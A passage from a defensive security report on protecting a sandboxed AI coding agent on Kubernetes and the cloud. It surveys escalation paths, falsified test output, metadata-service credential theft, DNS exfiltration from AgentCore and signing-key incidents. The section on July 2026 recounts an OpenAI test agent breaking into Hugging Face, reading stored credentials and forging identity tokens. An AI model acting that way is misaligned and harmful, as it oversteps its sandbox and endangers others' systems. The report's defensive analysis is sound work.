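| Read Secrets | Their full contents, even if the holder can only list them | Theft of the repository token and model API key, if the company stores them as Secrets |
| Create pods, or objects that manage pods | The Secrets and storage volumes that pods in the namespace can mount, and the identity of any service account there | A second pod with the agent's identity, files and keys |
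| Enter running pods | Commands inside the containers | Access to the agent's files and credentials from inside its own sandbox |
| Issue service-account tokens | New tokens for existing identities | A token in the agent's name, which the cloud may exchange for its role |
| Change admission rules | Weaker checks; with an admission webhook, a view of submitted objects and possibly the power to alter them | New agent pods with a different image or weaker settings |
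| Change the runtime class | Control over which runtime a name such as "gvisor" refers to | New agent pods that run as standard containers |
| Change network policy | Connections that the operator had blocked | A route for sending the agent's data to the attacker |

A service account is the identity a pod uses to authenticate to the API server. An admission webhook is an outside service that the API server calls to review each request.

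Permission to create pods is the one most likely to be underestimated, because it sounds routine for a developer or a deployment tool. According to the Kubernetes documentation, it implicitly gives access to much else in the namespace, and boundaries within a namespace are weak. Someone who can also create privileged pods, which have almost unrestricted access to the machine, may be able to take control of a node. The example company should therefore give the agent its own namespace and check who can create pods there.

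The nodes/proxy permission also lets its holder run commands in every pod on the nodes it covers, even when it is granted with only the "get" action, which normally means read-only access. These requests bypass both admission control and the audit log. Companies may grant this get-only permission to monitoring tools.

The table leaves out several permissions that can be used to gain all the others. A user with "escalate" or "bind" can grant rights they do not have, and a user with "impersonate" can act as another user. Someone who can create and approve certain certificate requests can obtain a certificate in the name of a system component. Members of the built-in group system:masters skip all permission checks, so removing their role assignments does not take away their access.

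Podala Narasimha would deny agents the rights to enter pods, read Secrets, request tokens or edit permissions. This matters most for agents that manage clusters. If an agent has one of these rights, an attacker who steers it with planted text may gain control of the cluster without escaping the sandbox. The coding agent in the example needs none of these rights.

A change to network policy or a command run inside the agent's pod can affect an agent that is already running, but a change to the runtime class or the admission rules affects only pods that start afterwards. This delays an attacker with cluster administrator rights very little, because they can delete the running pod and wait for its replacement.

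Anyone who can write directly to etcd, the cluster's database, can change permissions or create workloads without passing through admission control or appearing in the audit log. The provider runs etcd on the example company's managed cluster, so the company's own administrators normally cannot access it directly.

### The rights of the sandbox controller

Agent Sandbox adds another powerful identity to the cluster: its controller, which needs permission to manage the pods behind Sandbox objects. The installation instructions tell operators to check the controller's cluster roles and cluster role bindings, which can grant rights across all namespaces.

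The controller's rights can change between releases, so the company should check the ones installed on its own cluster. If the controller can create pods in every namespace, an attacker who controls it can gain access to much of what those namespaces contain. An attacker on the node where the controller runs can steal its token, so that node is as sensitive as the controller. The controller should therefore not run on the same nodes as the agents.

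Anyone who can create Sandbox objects can indirectly use the controller's rights, because a Sandbox contains the full configuration of a pod and the controller creates that pod on the user's behalf. Agent Sandbox's documentation shows how the configuration can name a service account, whose token then appears inside the pod. A user who cannot create pods directly may therefore be able to use a Sandbox to get a pod with another identity. The company should treat the right to create Sandboxes as equal to the right to create pods, unless an admission rule restricts what a Sandbox can contain.

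An attacker with the right to delete the definition of the Sandbox object type could stop all the company's agents with one request. According to Kubernetes, deleting that definition also deletes every Sandbox in every namespace.

### What the example admission policy can and cannot do

The ready-made policy for Agent Sandbox restricts what a Sandbox may contain. Besides requiring gVisor and blocking access to the node's network, disk, processes and pod tokens, Kubernetes's example rejects these settings:

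| Setting it rejects | What the setting could allow |
|---|---|
| Privileged containers | Access to the node's devices, past almost all restrictions |
| Added Linux capabilities, or failure to drop the default ones | Pieces of administrator power, such as changing network settings |
| Running as the root user | More power for code that finds a flaw in the sandbox |
| Changed kernel parameters | Changes to kernel settings that other pods may share |
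| An unmasked /proc directory | A view of kernel information that the runtime normally hides |
| Ports opened directly on the node | Traffic that avoids the cluster's network policies |
| No processor or memory limits | One agent using up the resources of its neighbours |

It also applies these checks to setup containers, which run before the main one. Otherwise a user could pair a harmless main container with a privileged setup container. In the project's tests, a real API server accepts the one compliant Sandbox and rejects all 17 faulty ones.

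The policy has gaps even when nobody attacks it. None of its listed controls stops a Sandbox from mounting a Secret, restricts which image it runs or limits where it can connect. Agent Sandbox's *Composing Sandbox with Network Policies* has the operator add network limits as a separate object. The policy checks only Sandbox objects, so the operator needs another rule to stop a user who can create ordinary pods. It checks that a Sandbox requests the runtime class named "gvisor", but not which program that name refers to on the node.

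The policy's rules and their binding are ordinary objects in the cluster, so a cluster administrator can delete either one, which ends enforcement, or edit the rules to exempt a particular pod.

The administrator may not need to do this. According to the Kubernetes documentation, admission control applies to requests that create, change or delete objects and cannot block reads. An intruder who only wants the agent's repository token can therefore read the Secret that contains it without changing the policy.

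Some admission controllers are built into the API server, which the provider runs on a managed cluster. An intruder may still be able to weaken their checks without turning them off. For example, labels on each namespace set how strict the built-in Pod Security controller is, so an intruder who can change those labels can loosen its checks.

An attacker on a node can also defeat admission rules enforced by a separate service. SUSE's *Threat Model* for such a service covers an attacker who has logged in with full rights to the node where it runs, and lists the mitigation as "N/A".

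The example policy is still worth installing. It stops developers from creating unsafe Sandboxes by mistake, and it stops attackers from creating them with stolen credentials that cannot edit policies. An intruder's request to delete the policy goes through the API server, so the audit log can record it. The company should send that log somewhere its cluster administrators cannot alter it, and set an alert for changes to admission policies.

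### Stolen data and false inputs

An attacker on the node or in the cluster can steal what the agent has or change the information it receives. In a theft, the attacker copies the source code, the prompts and the three credentials, and the agent continues to work normally.

An attacker who changes the agent's inputs can make the result wrong even when the model, the agent's program and gVisor all work correctly. Suppose the agent tries to fix a bug and two tests fail, but an attacker on the node replaces the test output with a report that all of them passed. The agent reasonably concludes that the fix works and submits it for review with a summary that mentions the passing tests.

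The attacker could falsify other inputs too:

- A changed source file could lead the agent to fix a problem that does not exist.
- A wrong clock could make an expired certificate appear valid.
- An altered reply from the model could make the agent run a command that the model never chose.

An attacker on the node can change the agent's instructions directly, or skip the model and change the command the agent is about to run. An attacker who only plants text in a ticket has to get the model to follow it. Podala Narasimha's strongest defence against planted text is to have one agent read untrusted material and another plan the privileged actions, in separate pods. If both pods are on a compromised node, the attacker can write directly into the planning agent's memory.

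The attacker in the example already has the repository token and could submit a malicious change without involving the agent. But if the attacker misleads the agent into submitting it, the change arrives as part of the agent's normal work, with a plausible explanation and at the expected time. Misleading the agent could also work where its credentials are kept off the node, because the agent makes the request itself.

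Some checks still work because they happen outside the cluster. The engineer reviews the change on the code host, which compares it with its own copy of the original code. If the attacker changed a source file and the agent submitted it, the difference will appear in the review. False test results won't appear there, but the company can catch them by rerunning the tests on a machine outside the cluster and ignoring the agent's report. Podala Narasimha regards the quality of review as the control that matters for misleading summaries and subtly harmful changes. Review gives very little protection if the engineer approves changes because the summary looks good.

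The repository's settings also limit the damage. If the code host requires an engineer's approval for every merge and the agent's token cannot override this, an attacker with the token can submit changes but not merge them. The engineer logs in through the company's identity provider, so controlling the node or the cluster does not by itself give the attacker that login.

The agent's logs are weak evidence of what happened. If they come from the compromised node, the attacker can alter them before they leave it. Even unaltered logs may show only that the agent received a report of passing tests and acted on it. Records from the code host and the model provider are more useful because the attacker cannot change them from the node. For example, if the provider keeps a record of the prompts, it would show what the agent had been told.

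An attacker who controls the cluster can mislead agents that have not started yet. If the attacker changes an Agent Sandbox template, new pods in the standby pool may contain an altered test runner before any engineer assigns them a ticket. Replacing a suspicious pod would not remove the altered test runner, because the replacement comes from the same template.

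## What changes when cloud administration is breached?

The example company's nodes, disks, storage bucket and managed cluster are objects in its cloud account. Administrators create, change and delete them through the cloud's management interface (a web console and the programming interface behind it). Those requests don't pass through gVisor, so an attacker with a cloud administrator's rights can copy or replace what the agent runs on without running any code in its pod.

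The company's cloud administrators and the provider's operators both have power over these objects, but different controls limit them. The company can restrict its administrators with its own policies and read a log of their requests. Provider operators work below the management interface, where the company's policies do not apply. The provider's hardware design, internal procedures and contract limit them instead.

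### What the management interface allows

| Management power | What an attacker gets | Effect on the example agent |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a disk | A duplicate to read on another machine | Theft of the source code and any credentials saved in files |
| Run commands on a virtual machine, or reset its administrator password | Control of that machine's operating system | Everything an attacker on the node can read or change |
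| Replace the machine image | The attacker's software on every new node | A gVisor pod on a kernel the attacker chose |
| Change roles | Wider permissions, or a new list of who may use a role | A workload token that opens more than one bucket |
| Change network rules | Connections the company had blocked | A route to the node, or a way to send data out |
| Grant access to the managed cluster | A cluster administrator's rights | Control over the agent's pod, image and identity |
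| Use encryption keys | Readable copies of encrypted data | Theft of the bucket's contents and the node's disk |
| Delete logs and backups | Less evidence, and no clean copy to restore | An investigation that depends on outside records |

A copy of the node's disk should not include the Secrets and workload tokens that Kubernetes mounts into a pod, because Kubernetes keeps them in memory. It may include the repository token, because Git can save that token in a plain-text file when the agent fetches the code.

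Disk encryption gives little protection against an attacker with cloud administrator access. The cloud's storage service decrypts data for anyone with permission to use the key, and an administrator can normally grant that permission. Disk encryption mainly protects against theft of the physical drive.

Careful Kubernetes permissions do not keep this attacker out of the cluster either. On Amazon's EKS, for example, a cloud administrator can make any identity in the account a cluster administrator by adding an access entry.

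### How attackers have used these powers

Microsoft (2026) describes an attack that relied mostly on ordinary management features. Microsoft believes the attackers, a group it calls Storm-2949, tricked employees into approving login prompts during a password reset. The stolen accounts had privileged roles in several Azure subscriptions, which Azure uses to group a customer's resources. One role made the attackers the owner of a vault, which stores passwords and keys.

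Within four minutes, the group changed the vault's access settings and read dozens of secrets. Microsoft believes these included credentials for the production application, which the group had already tried and failed to enter. The group also opened a database server's firewall, copied data and then deleted the firewall rules it had changed. It downloaded data from storage accounts over several days.

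The group got into virtual machines through two Azure features meant for maintenance and repair. One runs a command on a machine, and the other restores access for an administrator who has lost the password. The group used them to create an administrator account on one machine and install remote-access software on several others, without needing a flaw in the hypervisor. If those machines had been Kubernetes nodes, the group would have controlled the kernel under every gVisor pod on them.

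Storm-2949's roles covered only part of its victim's cloud. Microsoft (2025) describes another group, Storm-0501, that gained control of its victim's entire cloud. Storm-0501 took over an automated account that had the highest administrative role and no second login factor. It then made itself owner of all the Azure subscriptions available to it, copied the company's data, deleted storage accounts, snapshots and backups, and demanded a ransom over Microsoft Teams.

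Two kinds of protection hindered the deletion: resource locks, which guard against accidental deletion, and immutability policies, which prevent anyone from overwriting stored data. Storm-0501 used its rights to delete many of these protections. Where immutability policies held, the group encrypted the data with a new key and deleted the key. Azure keeps deleted keys recoverable for 90 days by default, so a customer can restore the key and decrypt the data.

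A backup protection therefore helps against this attacker only if a cloud administrator cannot remove it. Azure offers such a protection too. Once someone locks an immutability policy, no administrator can delete the policy before the retention period ends.

The Hacker News (2026) describes another case, in which a group called UNC6426 started with a developer's stolen GitHub token, a credential like the coding agent's, and fully breached the victim's cloud environment within 72 hours. The victim's AWS account trusted identities from GitHub, and the group used that trust to create an administrator role. According to SC Media, the group then shut down production servers and databases and decrypted application keys. The example company should check whether its cloud account trusts its code host, and which roles that trust makes available.

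### What the attacker can do with the coding agent

The agent's role can only read one bucket, but that limit does not apply to an attacker who administers the account. The attacker can read the bucket directly and change its files. If the agent downloads test data or software packages from the bucket, it will use the altered versions, and gVisor will allow this, as it is designed to.

Moving the repository token and model API key out of the pod may not help. If the company stores them in a vault in the same account, the attacker can grant itself access to the vault, as Storm-2949 did. If a credential broker in the account holds them, the attacker can take over the machine it runs on. To protect them, the company would have to keep them in a separate account with different administrators.

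The engineer's approval on the code host still protects the repository, as long as the cloud account holds no credential that can override it. If the product also runs in the breached account, however, the attacker can replace the production software directly, without having to get a malicious change past the reviewer.

The company can also set limits that an account's own administrators cannot lift. On AWS, it can apply service control policies to whole accounts from a separate management account. Such a policy could prevent everyone in the agent's account, including full administrators, from turning off logging. But an attacker who breaches the management account can remove the policy.

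### The metadata service

Storm-2949 also requested a token for a virtual machine's own identity from inside the machine and tried to read the vault with it. According to Microsoft, this failed because the identity did not have permission.

The token came from the cloud's metadata server, also called the *instance metadata service*. An administrator attaches a role to a machine, and a program on the machine requests the role's credentials from the service. On AWS, the program receives a temporary access key, secret key and session token, and uses them to sign requests to storage and other services.

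The metadata service is not reachable from the internet, but it does not distinguish between programs on the machine. *Amazon EC2 Credential Exfiltration* (packetmischief.ca, 2023) quotes a warning in Amazon's documentation that potentially any software on the machine can view the metadata. If the coding agent's pod can reach the service, code in the pod can obtain the node's role as well as the pod's own. The node's role may allow much more than reading one bucket.

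AWS has two versions of the service. The older one answers a simple web request, so an attacker who can make a program fetch an address of the attacker's choice (server-side request forgery) may get the credentials. The newer one requires the caller to first obtain a session token through a different kind of request, which most forged fetches cannot make. Code already running in the sandbox can make both requests, so the newer version does not stop it.

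Several settings can keep the sandbox away from the node's credentials:

- The pod has its own network address instead of using the node's network, which the example admission policy requires.
- A network rule blocks connections from agent pods to the metadata address.
- On AWS, the node accepts only the newer version and allows the reply one network step. The reply can then reach programs on the node but not a pod with its own network address.
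- On Google's GKE, Workload Identity Federation gives pods a substitute metadata server, which returns credentials for the pod's own identity.
- The node's role has very few permissions, so its credentials are worth little if the other settings fail.

By default, AWS's programming libraries look for credentials in the metadata service when they find none elsewhere. AWS's *IMDS credential provider* describes an environment variable that turns this off. This setting looks similar to those on the list but doesn't belong there, because it only changes how the libraries behave. Hostile code can ignore it and contact the service directly.

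A cloud administrator can reverse the settings that the cloud account controls. An attacker with those rights has little reason to do so, because the management interface already gives more access than the node's role does.

### How far the provider's staff can reach

The three large clouds document different kinds of limits on their own staff. Amazon says its staff have no way to log in to its Nitro servers, which run its EC2 virtual machines, or to read customers' data in memory, and it has included this commitment in its service terms. NCC Group, a security consultancy that Amazon hired, reviewed the design and reported in 2023 that it found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims.

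Microsoft and Google offer ways to control or record staff access. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets a customer approve or reject a support engineer's request to see its data. The customer has to turn this on, and it does not cover certain emergencies or legal demands. Google's Access Transparency logs staff access to customer content, with a reason for each entry. Google's Access Approval lets the customer decide on requests before staff get access. Both Google services have exceptions.

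Amazon makes the stronger claim, that no access route exists. But the claim applies to EC2's host machines and may not cover every managed service built on them. NCC Group reviewed the architecture, which cannot establish that every server follows it today. Microsoft and Google customers have to trust the provider to send every relevant request for approval and log every access. Auditors test whether staff at all three companies follow access procedures, but they check samples and could miss a single abuse.

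Public evidence suggests that breaches happen more often on the customer's side than on the provider's. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) covers incidents that Google's response teams handled in the second half of 2025. In 83% of the incidents involving major cloud and hosted software services, attackers first got in through identity problems, such as stolen credentials or deceived employees. Google also says that the software attacks it saw on its own cloud did not breach the core infrastructure. Google is reporting on itself here, and a customer would struggle to detect a quiet breach at that level.

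For the example company, a malicious operator at the cloud provider is therefore a less likely attacker than someone with a stolen administrator login. Such an operator is also the attacker the company can do least to stop through its own settings, unless it uses confidential computing.

### AgentCore: a sandbox that the provider runs

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a managed service for running AI agents. AWS operates the host machines and the sandbox, so a company that uses it has no nodes or cluster of its own to protect. The company still has a cloud account with administrators, and it depends more on AWS's operators than it would if it ran its own cluster.

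AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* says that each user session gets its own microVM, with separate processor resources, memory and files. When the session ends, AWS destroys the microVM and clears its memory. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* states that AgentCore does not enforce the link between users and sessions, so the customer has to make sure that each user reaches only their own session.

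Each agent also has an execution role, which determines what it can do in the cloud account. The microVM has its own metadata service that supplies the role's credentials, and AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code inside the microVM can obtain them, whichever network mode the customer chose. AWS suggests having the agent request narrower credentials for a particular task. This helps against mistakes, but hostile code in the same microVM can still get the full role's credentials from the metadata service, so the role itself has to be narrow.

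The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that the default role in AgentCore's starter toolkit gave read access to every S3 storage bucket in the account and full access to the account's stored secrets. AWS says the policies its AgentCore command-line tool creates are for development and testing, and tells customers not to use them in production.

A cloud administrator can enter a running session without a sandbox escape. AWS has separate permissions for running a command in a session and for opening an interactive shell there. Either gives access to the session's files and credentials. AWS's audit service, CloudTrail, records who made each call, so the company should keep a copy of those records outside the account.

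InfoQ (2026) reported in August on a second option, which runs agents on EC2 machines in the customer's own account. Sessions there can last up to fourteen days, compared with eight hours in a microVM. According to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*, agents that share a machine are not isolated from each other, even in containers. The example company should therefore not run its coding agent on the same machine as an agent it trusts less.

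### The Sandbox mode that still resolved names

AgentCore's Code Interpreter, a tool that runs code for agents, has a network setting called Sandbox mode. AWS originally described it as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust found that code in this mode could still look up any domain name. An attacker who owns a domain can control the server that answers lookups for it, so hostile code can send out stolen data in the names it looks up and receive instructions in the answers.

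The attacker only needed to run code in the interpreter, and text planted in a spreadsheet could supply that code. This required no control of the host or the cloud account. The microVM worked as designed. The damage depended on the execution role, because the code could read whatever the role allowed and send it out through the lookups.

BeyondTrust reported the problem to AWS in September 2025. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but had withdrawn it by the middle of the month. In December, AWS said it would change the documentation instead. When BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, AWS replied that its services were "operating as expected" and that name resolution was on so that S3 would work. It recommended that anyone who needed complete isolation use VPC mode, which connects the interpreter to a private network the customer controls.

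The documentation now specifies only "limited external network access". Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had independently found the same behaviour and quotes a version of the documentation that explicitly mentioned name resolution. By May 2026, AWS's *Resource management* listed only access to S3.

AWS fixed the problem after the publicity. BeyondTrust dates the fix to 15 April 2026 and says stealing data through name lookups no longer works. Reports from March that AWS would leave the behaviour in place are out of date.

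Sandbox mode is still not fully isolated. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* confirms that domain names outside S3 no longer resolve, but finds that code in the sandbox can read and write S3 buckets belonging to other organisations, even without an execution role. An attacker could use such a bucket to collect stolen data and send commands. Sonrai regards this as intended behaviour that weakens security. It recommends VPC mode, with rules that allow access only to the buckets the agent needs.

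Unit 42 also found that AgentCore's metadata service accepted the older, simple kind of request. For agents deployed since 14 February 2026, the service accepts only the newer kind. AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration* describes a setting that lets customers require the newer kind for older agents. The Code Interpreter accepts both kinds by default, but this makes little difference because its purpose is to run arbitrary code.

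If the example company moved its coding agent to AgentCore, AWS would patch the host and maintain the microVM boundary. The company would still have to choose a role that can read only the one bucket, and VPC mode with routes only to that bucket, the code host and the model provider. An attacker who took over the company's cloud account could change both the role and the network settings.

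## What changes when the shared identity system is breached?

The storage bucket and the code repository grant access to anyone who presents an acceptable token. An attacker who can obtain tokens in the name of another person or program can read the bucket or approve a merge from any computer, without entering the agent's pod, its node or its cluster.

The example company depends on two issuers. Its cluster issues the workload token that the agent exchanges for a cloud role, and its identity provider issues the logins of its engineers and administrators. An attacker who controls the identity provider probably gains the cluster too, because the cluster's administrators log in through it. The ability to forge the cluster's tokens does not give an attacker an engineer's login.

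### How the agent's token reaches the bucket

Suppose the agent needs a test file from the bucket. On Amazon's EKS, with IAM Roles for Service Accounts, the request takes four steps:

1. The kubelet requests a token for the agent's service account. The API server writes an issuer (this cluster), a subject (the service account), an audience (the cloud's token service) and an expiry time into the token, and signs it with the cluster's signing key. The kubelet saves the token as a file in the pod.
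2. The agent's cloud library sends the token to the token service and names the role it wants.
3. The token service checks the token with the cluster's public key, which anyone can download. If the role's rules list this service account, the service returns temporary credentials.
4. The library signs its request for the file with those credentials, and the storage service checks what the role permits.

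Some other products put a helper program on the node between the pod and the token service, but the cloud still has to decide whether to accept the cluster's word. A verifier accepts a token when all of these are true:

- The signature is valid under a key that belongs to the stated issuer.
- The verifier trusts that issuer.
- The token names this verifier as its audience.
- The token has not expired.

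This test does not depend on any property of the sandbox. The token does not record whether gVisor confines the pod, so the token service treats the coding agent the same as an attacker who has copied the token file to a laptop. An administrator can add conditions, such as a permitted network address, but an attacker on the node meets those too.

A stolen copy of a pod's token can still be used after the pod is deleted. The cluster's API server rejects it, but the cloud's token service accepts it until it expires because that service does not check with the cluster whether the pod still exists.

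### Four breaches compared

| What the attacker has | Reach | Duration | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen token, such as the agent's workload token | One identity, at the service the token names | Until it expires, plus the life of any credentials obtained with it | Close the leak, and revoke those credentials or wait |
| A stolen long-lived secret, such as the model API key | Whatever that secret permits | Until someone revokes it, which may take months | Revoke it and replace it everywhere it is in use |
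| A captured administrator account at the identity provider | Potentially everyone who logs in through the provider | Until the company removes the account's access and everything the attacker created with it | End its sessions, restore its login, and find and undo the changes |
| A stolen signing key | Any identity the key can vouch for, at every service that trusts it | Until those services stop accepting the key | Replace the key, make every verifier drop the old one, and end sessions that began with forged tokens |

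When an attacker takes over an administrator account, the provider's log usually records it, because the attacker has to change something to use the account, such as resetting a password. An attacker with a signing key can make tokens on a private computer, so the provider's log doesn't record their creation.

### Working through a one-hour token

The cluster issues the agent a token at 09:00 that expires at 10:00. An attacker with no other access copies it from a log file at 09:20. The role's sessions last up to an hour.

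| Time | Attacker with the copied token | Attacker who copied the cluster's signing key instead |
|---|---|---|
| 09:20 | Can take on the bucket role | Can take on any cloud role that trusts the cluster |
| 10:00 | Can no longer exchange the token, but credentials obtained at 09:59 still work | Makes a new token |
| 11:00 | Has nothing that works | Makes a new token |
| A month later | Has nothing that works | Makes a new token, unless the company has replaced the key |

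The copied token is useful for at most 100 minutes, because it had 40 minutes left and a role session begun just before it expires can last another 60. Cutting the token's lifetime to ten minutes, the minimum Kubernetes allows, would still leave up to 70 minutes, because AWS does not let a company set a role's maximum session below one hour. An administrator who notices the theft can end the access sooner by denying every session that began before a chosen time. The company also has to check its settings, since Amazon's default lifetime for this kind of token is 24 hours rather than one.

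None of this affects an attacker who has the signing key, because the verifier reads the expiry time from the token, and the attacker chooses that time when forging the token.

### The engineer's approval

Even human review depends on a login. The code host accepts a signed statement from the company's identity provider that the engineer has logged in, and attributes everything in that session to her.

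An attacker with the identity provider's signing key can produce that statement. An attacker with an administrator account at the provider may be able to reset the engineer's password and second login factor, then log in as her. Either attacker could submit a malicious change with the agent's repository token and approve it in the engineer's name, and the code host would record an ordinary review. Requiring a second engineer's approval would not help, because the attacker could impersonate that engineer in the same way.

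Whether an attacker can get into the code host with a forged company login depends on how the host handles accounts. GitHub lets engineers keep personal accounts, with their own passwords and second factors, and adds the company login as a further check, so a forged login alone does not let an attacker in. GitHub also offers accounts that the identity provider manages entirely. These make it easy to remove someone who leaves, but a forged login is then enough to get in.

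For the most important changes, the company could require a signature from a hardware key that the engineer holds. Its release system would check the signature against a list of approved keys that identity administrators cannot edit. Administrators of the code host and the release system need the same protection, because an attacker who can log in as one of them can turn off the signature requirement.

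### Storm-0558 and the 2016 key

The best-documented theft of a signing key happened at Microsoft. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a group called Storm-0558 used the key in May and June 2023 to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The group, which the Board links to the Chinese government, downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department.

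Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. The company had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing such keys altogether after a manual replacement contributed to a large outage. It had no alert for old keys, and this one still worked in 2023.

A consumer key should not have opened government mailboxes. This one did because Microsoft had begun to publish its consumer and business keys in one list, and the software that checked tokens did not properly distinguish between them. It accepted tokens with a valid signature even though the signing key belonged to the wrong issuer. As a result, anyone holding the key could open essentially any Exchange Online account.

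The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion, through a custom alert on a log available only to customers with a more expensive licence. Microsoft initially assumed that the attackers were using ordinary stolen credentials. Between 24 June and 3 July, Microsoft revoked the key, cleared stored credentials derived from the key, and fixed the flaw. Storm-0558 switched to phishing almost immediately, which suggests that the revocation worked.

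The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft but still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. This matters to customers too, because replacing a key does not prevent someone from stealing the new one the same way.

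### Forgery without a stolen key

A verifier that checks too little can also make forgery possible. In *One Token to rule them all*, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema describes a flaw in Entra ID, the identity provider behind Microsoft 365 and Azure. He reported the flaw (CVE-2025-55241) to Microsoft in July 2025.

When Microsoft's services called one another, they used undocumented "actor tokens" to act on behalf of users. An older directory interface accepted these tokens without properly checking which customer they came from. Someone with a token from their own test directory could therefore have acted as any user at any other customer, including the highest administrator. The only exception Mollema makes is for the separate clouds for national governments, which he could not test.

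The tokens lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke them. They also bypassed the customer's login policies. Issuing them or using them to read the directory left no record. Changes made with them usually left one, but under the name of a real administrator. If the example company had used Entra ID, an attacker could have created an account with access to its code host and taken control of its Azure subscriptions.

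Microsoft deployed a fix three days after the report and told Mollema that its internal records showed no abuse. No customer setting could have prevented the attack, so a company that relies on Entra ID has to include Microsoft's token-checking code in the trusted computing base for its merges.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, attackers stole tokens on a large scale without breaching their victims' identity providers. They took the tokens from Drift, a chat agent that Salesloft sold for corporate websites. Drift held OAuth tokens for its customers' other systems. OAuth is a standard that lets a person authorize one application to act in another. The attackers also took refresh tokens, which an application uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire, so short-lived access tokens gave little protection.

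A group known as UNC6395 used Salesloft Drift tokens to take data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 August and at least 18 August. Google counted more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025). It found no flaw in Salesforce itself. Two days after posting that finding in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) updated the article to extend the warning to every token stored in or connected to Drift.

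According to Salesloft's statement, quoted by SecurityWeek (2025), the attackers had access to its GitHub account from March to June. They later entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens there. On 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which cancelled the old tokens, but it did not mention that anyone had stolen them (Krebs on Security, 2025).

A company takes the same risk when it connects an agent product to its own systems. Even if the company's identity provider is secure, the agent's vendor holds credentials that work without another login.

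### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. This intrusion reached far fewer outsiders but involved several kinds of credential theft. The agent operated from a sandbox at another company. According to Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the sandbox had no direct network path to Hugging Face's cluster. The agent got in through files that a data-processing service read.

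Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) reconstructs what followed as a sequence of twelve steps and counts ten of them as simple reads of something already stored there. Delinea sells identity-security products, so its emphasis is unsurprising, but the details come from Hugging Face's own account:

- A database password with no expiry opened an internal database, which the agent read but did not change.
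- The agent used the cluster's own token service to obtain new service-account tokens, valid for 24 hours.
- One stored object contained 136 keys.
- One of those credentials, which several clusters shared, gave unrestricted rights over two clusters within a second and later over most of the others.
- A signing key let the agent make its own identity tokens.

The damage was small compared with this access. Investigators saw the forged tokens used only on the agent's own private datasets, and the only customer content the agent reached was five datasets of benchmark solutions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* also describes a compromised GitHub application that let the agent write code and open pull requests, which are proposed changes awaiting review. The agent opened one to test the build system, but none of its changes shipped.

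Hugging Face's first disclosure, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reports that the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised nodes. The company also replaced the signing key. An attacker who used that key more widely could have done much more harm, so the actual harm is a poor measure of how dangerous the attacker's position was.

### Limiting what one key can do

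When an attacker holds the signing key, a service that looks only at the token cannot detect a forgery because, as Delinea points out, every forged token is valid. The Board describes an alternative called the *stateful token*, which the issuer records in a database and the service looks up before accepting. A forged token has no entry in the database, so the service can reject it. Google rebuilt its identity system to use stateful tokens wherever possible.

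The Board notes that outside services relying on a cloud provider's identity system cannot use this method, which would rule it out for the example company's code host. It would not work for the cloud's token service either, because that service has no list of the tokens that the company's cluster has issued.

The Board also recommends automatically replacing keys often, perhaps monthly, and using separate keys for each customer. Frequent replacement limits how long an attacker can use a key whose theft goes undetected, provided they cannot steal the new key too. With separate keys, a single stolen key puts fewer customers at risk.

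SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, applies the same idea within a company. It divides programs into *trust domains*, each with its own signing keys. The example company might put its agents in one domain and its payment systems in another. A verifier reads the domain from a program's identity and uses only that domain's public keys to check it, so an attacker with the agents' signing key cannot forge a payment system's identity. Microsoft's software failed to make this check between consumer and business keys. Administrators can set up two domains to recognise each other's programs, but they must then decide what each domain's programs may do in the other.

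SPIRE, a widely used implementation, runs a server that holds the domain's key and a helper on every node. When a program requests an identity, the helper identifies the program using information from the node's kernel and, on Kubernetes, the kubelet. An attacker who controls the node can falsify that information and collect any identity the server allows on that node. The separation between domains also fails if one administrator account can control both domains' servers.

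### Tokens bound to a key

Most of the tokens described so far are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who has a copy. A bound token also identifies a public key, and the program using it has to sign something with the matching private key. The verifier checks both the token and the signature. DPoP, an extension of OAuth, does this for individual web requests. SPIFFE's certificates do it when a program opens an encrypted connection, although SPIFFE also defines a bearer token.

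The Board says binding can eliminate token theft and replay. It would have stopped the attacker who found a token in a log file at 09:20, because the private key was not in the log. It does not stop an attacker on the node if the private key is in the pod's memory, since that attacker can copy both the token and the key. Keeping the key in a security chip prevents the attacker from copying it, but they can still have the chip sign requests for as long as they have access.

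AWS's request signing has a similar limit. The Board points out that a captured request is of little use because its signature covers only that action. But someone who copies all the temporary credentials behind it, including the secret key, can sign new requests. Binding also does not protect against a stolen issuer key, because the attacker can issue a token that names their own public key.

### Identities made for agents

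An agent that uses an employee's login is hard to tell apart from the employee in a log, and hard to switch off without also locking out the employee. The large cloud providers now offer separate identities for agents.

| Product | What it provides | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | A distinct kind of directory identity, with a responsible person, access policies and logs | Entra's signing keys, its token checks and the customer's identity administrators; the credential of the "blueprint" from which a group of agents derives its identities |
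| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity | An identity for each agent and an encrypted store for its OAuth tokens and API keys | AWS, the account's administrators, and the runtime that receives a key when the agent needs it |
| Google Cloud's agent identity | A SPIFFE identity for each agent on Google's managed runtime, with tokens bound to its certificate | Google's certificate authority, the cloud account's administrators, and the runtime that holds the private key |

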